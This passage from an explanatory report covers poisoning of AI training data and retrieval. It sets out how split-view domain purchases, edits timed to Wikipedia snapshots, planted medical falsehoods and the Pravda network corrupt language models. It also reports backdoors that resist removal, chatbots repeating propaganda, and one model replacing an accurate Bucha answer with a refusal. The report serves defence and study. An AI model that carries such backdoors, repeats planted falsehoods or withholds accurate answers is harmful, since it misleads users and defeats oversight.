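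The scanners also return the text that triggered each flag, so a person can check it. A reviewer will quickly dismiss "make sure" in a list of summaries, but "Guatemala" in most of a model's poems calls for an investigation. If each check took ten minutes, reviewing the website's 5,090 flags would take about 850 hours, far less time than inspecting 100,000 models.

A pass is evidence only against the kind of poison the scanner can detect. In the example, it lowers the chance of such poisoning from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000. It would lower the chance of poison in a task missing from the scanner's list very little.

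### Repairing a flagged model

The safest fix is to go back to a model from before the poisoning and retrain it without the suspect data. This is affordable for a short fine-tuning run but may be too expensive for pretraining. If the developer fine-tuned with LoRA and kept the adapter separate, deleting it restores the original weights exactly, but also removes everything useful that the fine-tuning taught.

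Retraining works only if the developer removes enough of the poison. In the *Phantom Transfer* experiments, models trained on filtered data usually kept the planted preference, and so did many of those trained on rewritten answers. Models trained on answers that the same teacher wrote without the preference scored near zero for it. The developer should therefore discard everything from the suspect source rather than try to pick out the bad examples. This requires good records of where the data came from.

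A change in the training method can also help when the bad source is unknown. In *PoisonForge*, the models normally learned to predict only the response in each example. Training them to predict the instruction as well substantially reduced the attack's success. This was a side experiment, and an attacker who expected the change might find a way round it.

Further training on clean data avoids retraining from scratch but is less dependable. Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor faded slowly with training on ordinary clean text and much faster with training on examples that directly opposed it. A scanner could show the developer what to oppose. *Localize-and-Detect* returned the exact planted text among its candidates for 25 of the 72 Llama models with a fixed name or sentence planted in them. A developer who found "Guatemala" could fine-tune the model on ordinary poems and then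 test it with new titles. Testing related tasks would also be wise, since 23 of the 108 poisoned Llama models often produced their planted content on some other task.

The third option is to cut the behaviour out of the model. *ToxScreen* tested pruning, which deletes part of a network. The hope was that a backdoor would occupy a smaller part of the network than general knowledge does. The researchers measured the damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. The models scored 58% before pruning.

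| What they removed | Backdoor that stops refusals | Backdoor that makes answers negative | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 46% | 58% |
| Half of the attention heads | 10% | about 26% | 43–45% |
| Half of the MLP layers | 7% | about 26% | 43–45% |

Pruning weakened the first backdoor more than it weakened general ability, as the researchers had hoped, but the loss of ability was still severe. They report that the models kept about 75% of their original MMLU score. Guessing would score 25%, however, and the models kept only about 58% of their original advantage over guessing.

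The second backdoor was spread through the network at least as widely as general knowledge. When the researchers deleted 90% of the network, MMLU scores fell to the level of guessing, but the backdoor's success rate rose to between 61% and 81%. A developer who has the earlier model and a record of the data sources would do better to retrain. A developer who has neither can train against the behaviour the scanner found, but will not know whether the model contains another backdoor.

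## False medical and political claims placed on the web

The planted preferences in the last section were strongest when a developer took a whole dataset from the attacker. Someone who publishes false text on the open web must instead rely on a developer's software to collect it for training, or on a chatbot to find it through a search to answer a question.

### Pages that change after someone lists them

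Large image datasets are usually distributed as lists of web addresses, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the pictures themselves. LAION-400M, for example, consists of about 400 million addresses with a caption for each, and anyone who wants to train on it has to download the pictures. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the picture at an address can change between the day the maintainer lists it and the day a user downloads it. They called an attack that exploits this "split-view poisoning".

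An attacker can change an image by buying the domain that hosts it. Owners often let domain names expire, and anyone can then register them. In August 2022, expired domains held between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images in each of the ten datasets the researchers first studied. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Even a new dataset could contain expired domains. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

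The buyer can't change the captions, so he has to choose domains whose captions suit his purpose. To test whether this was enough, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time. When the aim was to make a safety filter classify a harmless picture as obscene, the attack worked more than 90% of the time.

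Carlini and colleagues also bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests sent to them, returning an error message instead of a picture. They counted more than 800 downloads of the datasets that a real attacker could have poisoned. They looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none. One domain seemed suspicious, but its new owner was only serving advertisements.

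Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, and a false edit made just before a snapshot stays in it permanently. At the time of the study, the snapshot software copied the English articles on the 1st and 20th of each month in a fixed order, so the researchers could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach an article. About 32% of reversals took more than an hour. From these figures, they estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. For other languages, the median estimate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves, and they acknowledge that editing limits and bans would keep a real attacker well below these rates.

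### The checks that maintainers added

The prices and download counts belong to 2022 and 2023, and some of the datasets have become safer since. Carlini and colleagues proposed that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of every picture. A hash is a short string calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same one. If x is the original picture and x′ the downloaded one, the user keeps x′ only if

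H(x′) = H(x)

Six datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with such hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper did not include hashes.

The hash check rejects any picture that has changed at all, and websites routinely resize, crop and compress pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. A user who enforced the check would discard 62% of the pictures still available, almost all of them harmless. Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture that passes them.

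For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. Since editors took about 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, this would protect about 90% of articles (1 − 2.5/24) from a randomly timed malicious edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. Editors reverse about 50% of malicious edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would leave a fifth as many in the snapshot. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the problem before the paper came out.

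### Medical falsehoods in 0.001% of the text

None of these checks would stop a page that was false when its author first published it. In a January 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues tested how such pages could affect a medical language model.

Researchers used the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. According to TechSpot, they chose 20 topics in each of three fields: general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of the documents mentioned at least one of the 60 topics. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write convincing falsehoods and used them to replace 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one field. Models trained on the altered collections repeated falsehoods about the targeted topics and also produced more harmful text about other medical subjects.

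The researchers then reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of all the training text. This was one million tokens out of 100 billion, in 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Harmful answers still increased by 4.8%, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. TechSpot reports instead that over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information.

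These figures may be compatible, since one is an increase and the other a level, but the size of the effect depends on whether the increase is in percentage points or relative. If it was 4.8 percentage points, the rate rose from about 2% to about 7%. If it was relative, the rate rose only from about 6.7% to 7%, and a clean model would have been nearly as dangerous.

The researchers calculated that poisoning a model trained on two trillion tokens, such as Meta's largest Llama 2, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. They assumed that the poisoned share of the training data must stay constant as the dataset grows. Installing a backdoor takes a nearly constant number of documents, but a false claim about a common drug competes with many accurate pages about the same drug, so a constant share may be the better assumption here.

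On five standard medical benchmarks, the poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones, so a hospital that chose a model by its benchmark score would have had no warning. A test that covers all of medicine has few questions on any one topic and can therefore miss false claims about a single topic. Careful prompting and further training on instructions did not repair the models.

The research team carried out the attack entirely in the laboratory. According to NYU Langone Health, where the team works, it showed that someone could use a web page's invisible code to hide a fabricated study, for instance one claiming that surgeons can safely open a skull without anaesthesia. A visitor would see nothing wrong, but a program collecting text might store the study. About 27.4% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources.

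### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Because benchmarks did not detect the poisoning, Alber and colleagues tried checking each answer as the model produced it. Their program extracts the medical terms and claims from an answer and compares them with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of concepts and the established relationships between them. For example, the graph might link a drug to the diseases it treats, and the program would flag an answer that recommends the drug for any other disease. The check runs on ordinary computers and does not need access to the model's weights or training data.

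It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of the content it flagged was harmful, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. (The review also gives a combined F1 score of 85.7%, which implies that the second figure should be nearer 80%.)

As with the scanners in the last section, most flags would probably be wrong in practice, because harmful answers are rarer in a hospital than in a test. If the test contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the program flagged about 21% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if 70 of 1,000 answers were harmful, only about a quarter of the flags would be correct. That might be tolerable if a flag only prompted a doctor to recheck the answer, but much less so if it blocked the answer.

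The graph must also be accurate. TechSpot notes that even PubMed, the standard database of medical research, contains papers on treatments that doctors have since abandoned. Checking claims against a graph built from old papers could result in an outdated treatment being approved and its replacement being flagged.

### The Pravda network

Medical poisoning of this kind remains an experiment, but Russian propagandists appear to have tried something similar with political claims. The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the newspaper, is a group of about 150 websites that publish pro-Russian articles in dozens of languages. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a NewsGuard report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) explains that the sites mostly copy Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators.

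Few people read the network's articles. One of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, concluded that the articles were probably meant for machines. Its researchers called the practice "LLM grooming" and made their case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The German public broadcaster NDR reached the same view after analysing the network's German site, which had published more than 800,000 articles in three years, 80% of them sourced from Telegram channels (Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes the investigation). The small readership is good circumstantial evidence that the network was aimed at machines, but it doesn't show that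 the network succeeded in influencing them.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, questioned ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. Meduza (2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers.

That October, by contrast, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reported little evidence that anyone had manipulated the chatbots. The researchers put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites, according to figures quoted by the University of Technology Sydney (2025). The researchers attributed these answers to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds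 few reliable sources.

Two audits from 2026 looked beyond the Pravda network. InternetUA (2026) reports that in July the British think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. In October, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on claims that appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but hardly anywhere else.

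| Audit | What the questions were about | Results |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False stories spread by the Pravda network | 33% of answers repeated a claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, October 2025 | A range of Kremlin-linked claims | 5% repeated disinformation |
| Demos, July 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned organisation | About 17% supported the claims; 31% used them without mentioning their origin |
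| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 70% (Claude) and 71% (Mistral) repeated a claim |

### Why the audits disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of questions. Suppose chatbots repeat a false claim in 70% of answers about data voids and 5% of answers about anything else. The measured rate would be 5% if no questions concerned a void, 33% if 43% did, and 70% if all did, even though the chatbots behaved the same way each time. None of the four audits used a random sample of the questions people ask, so none can show how often ordinary users see these claims.

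The wording of the prompt also matters. One of NewsGuard's prompts was "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", according to The Daily Declaration (2025). The question falsely assumes that the Ukrainian president had banned Donald Trump's social network. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, records no reference to a Pravda site in the answers. A chatbot designed to be helpful may go along with the false assumption in a "why" question but correct it when the user asks whether the story is true. Both tests are reasonable, since people who have already heard a rumour might well ask the loaded version.

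The auditors also counted different things. The Global Disinformation Index counted a claim as repeated even if the chatbot then questioned it. Among answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. That is about 20% of all Claude's answers about such claims and 34% of Mistral's, much lower than the 70% repetition rate. Demos found that 52% of answers explicitly refuted the claims.

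Chatbot answers also vary by chance. When the Global Disinformation Index asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral sometimes answered that it had, sometimes attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry, with or without a warning, and sometimes reported no evidence for it. An auditor who asked only once could have recorded any of these answers.

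The language of a question can also affect whether a model repeats propaganda. The Ukrainian initiative Policy Genome asked six models about seven Russian narratives in English, Ukrainian and Russian. According to 24 Kanal (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 gave correct or partly correct answers to all the questions in English and Ukrainian, but supported Russian propaganda in two of its seven answers in Russian (29%). Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, did so in six of its seven answers in Russian (86%), but refused to answer most of the questions in English. Developers' choices may explain these results better than outside poisoning does. In one recorded case, Alice wrote an accurate answer about the Bucha massacre and then replaced it with a refusal.

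### Learned in training or found by searching

Many accounts of the Pravda network treat training and searching as the same thing. NewsGuard wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data", but Meduza's headline referred to training data. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* went further, stating that developers incorporate the network's articles into training data.

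If a model learned a false claim in training, the claim is in its weights and the model may repeat it without searching the web. If the chatbot found the claim by searching, the weights may be sound, and the chatbot is relying on a bad record, much as the planners at Minab relied on an outdated one. A search tool can exclude a page quickly, but a developer may have to retrain the model to remove what it learned. The review *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* warns that people can mistake the effects of poisoned training for an attack on the running system, and so look for the fault in the wrong place.

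The Global Disinformation Index's audit mainly shows models retrieving claims from the web. The claim about Volnoye dated from July 2026, and Claude's answer described the reports it had found. Demos found that Mistral supported a false story about Ukrainian officials mining cryptocurrency at power stations and cited the sanctioned foundation's article as its source. The links that Alyukov and colleagues counted are also evidence of retrieval, as are referrals from chatbots to the sites. According to 24 Kanal, Claude supplied almost 10% of the referrals to News Pravda in the last quarter of 2025.

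A chatbot may have searched the web even when its answer has no citations. Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways during the October 2026 audit, and only one of them produced citations. NDR's finding that chatbots named the Pravda network in only two of 30 queries may therefore understate how often they used it. NewsGuard's 33% could include answers from both web searches and training data, because some of its stories were almost three years old and the models could have been trained on them.

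An auditor could learn more by asking each question twice, with and without web search. If the false claim disappeared without search, the chatbot had probably retrieved it. If it remained, the model had probably learned it in training, though not necessarily from the Pravda network, which mostly copies stories already published elsewhere. To show that the network was responsible, a developer would have to find its articles in the training data and compare models trained with and without them. None of these audits did so. They provide good evidence that chatbots retrieve propaganda when better sources are scarce, but very little evidence that the network has changed what any model learned.

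Manipulation is also possible where reliable sources are lacking. Anyone can create a data void by inventing an event, since reputable newspapers don't report events that never happened. Leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a separate Russian contractor, suggest that propagandists understand the value of search. According to Glavcom's (2026) account of a Bloomberg investigation, the plans included about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, intended to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms.

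Blocking known propaganda sites from search results may do little on its own to keep a model from repeating false claims. The Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. Yet about as many answers agreed with the false claim in both conditions (10 in one and 13 in the other). The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Other sites may have copied the same stories, which would limit the effect of any such list.

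### Records of where data came from

On 22 May 2025, the American cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on protecting the data used to train and run AI systems (CISA, *AI Data Security*; Davis Wright Tremaine, *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems*, 2025). The guidance covers both split-view poisoning and edits timed to precede a snapshot (Alston & Bird, 2025).

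It advises developers to use reliable sources, check hashes and record how they obtained and changed each dataset. Dataversity says they should sign these records cryptographically. A digital signature lets anyone confirm who approved a record and that nobody has altered it since. Periop Leader (2025) adds that users should ask for certification of the models they obtain and for "content credentials", which are attached to a file and describe its origin and editing history.

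Together with the measures that Carlini and colleagues proposed, these controls would deal with the attacks in this section as follows.

| Control | Picture swapped after listing | False edit just before a snapshot | Page that was false from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hashes | Detect the swap | Miss the edit | Miss the falsehood |
| A fixed copy of every file | Prevents the swap | Preserves the edit | Preserves the falsehood |
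| A snapshot held for review | No effect | Removes most such edits | No effect unless a reviewer recognises it |
| A list of approved sources | Misses the swap if the domain is on the list | Misses the edit if Wikipedia is on the list | Excludes the page if its site is not on the list |
| Signed records of origin | Show which files to remove later | Show which edit to remove later | Show which pages to remove later |

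Signed records are most useful after someone has discovered a problem. If a developer learns that a website published fabricated medical studies, they can use the records to find which documents came from that site and which models were trained on them.

This much record-keeping may be too expensive for the largest models. CPO Magazine considers the recommended source checks practical for small, single-purpose systems but doubts they would work for the amounts of data large language models need. A hospital could approve every source for a model that answers questions about medicines, but a company that trains on trillions of words from the web cannot have people examine each site. The company could still hash and sign whatever it collects.

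Even perfect records don't show whether what a source says is true. A false article on a Pravda site has a valid hash, and a signed record could correctly state which site published it and when. Approved sources also make mistakes, and a strict list of them would leave out accurate pages from small or unfamiliar sites. This would introduce the kind of selection bias that the lender and the hospitals faced.

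Carlini and colleagues also mention that web data with no trusted original could be accepted only if many different websites agree on it. That would make a lone attacker's work harder, but the Pravda network publishes the same stories on about 150 domains. A program would count these copies as independent evidence unless it could trace them to the same Telegram channel or state news agency.

A developer therefore has to check important claims against evidence from outside the source, as the knowledge graph does for medicine. For recent news, there is often no such evidence. In its answer about Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it had found no independent confirmation, so the user at least knew who was making the claim.
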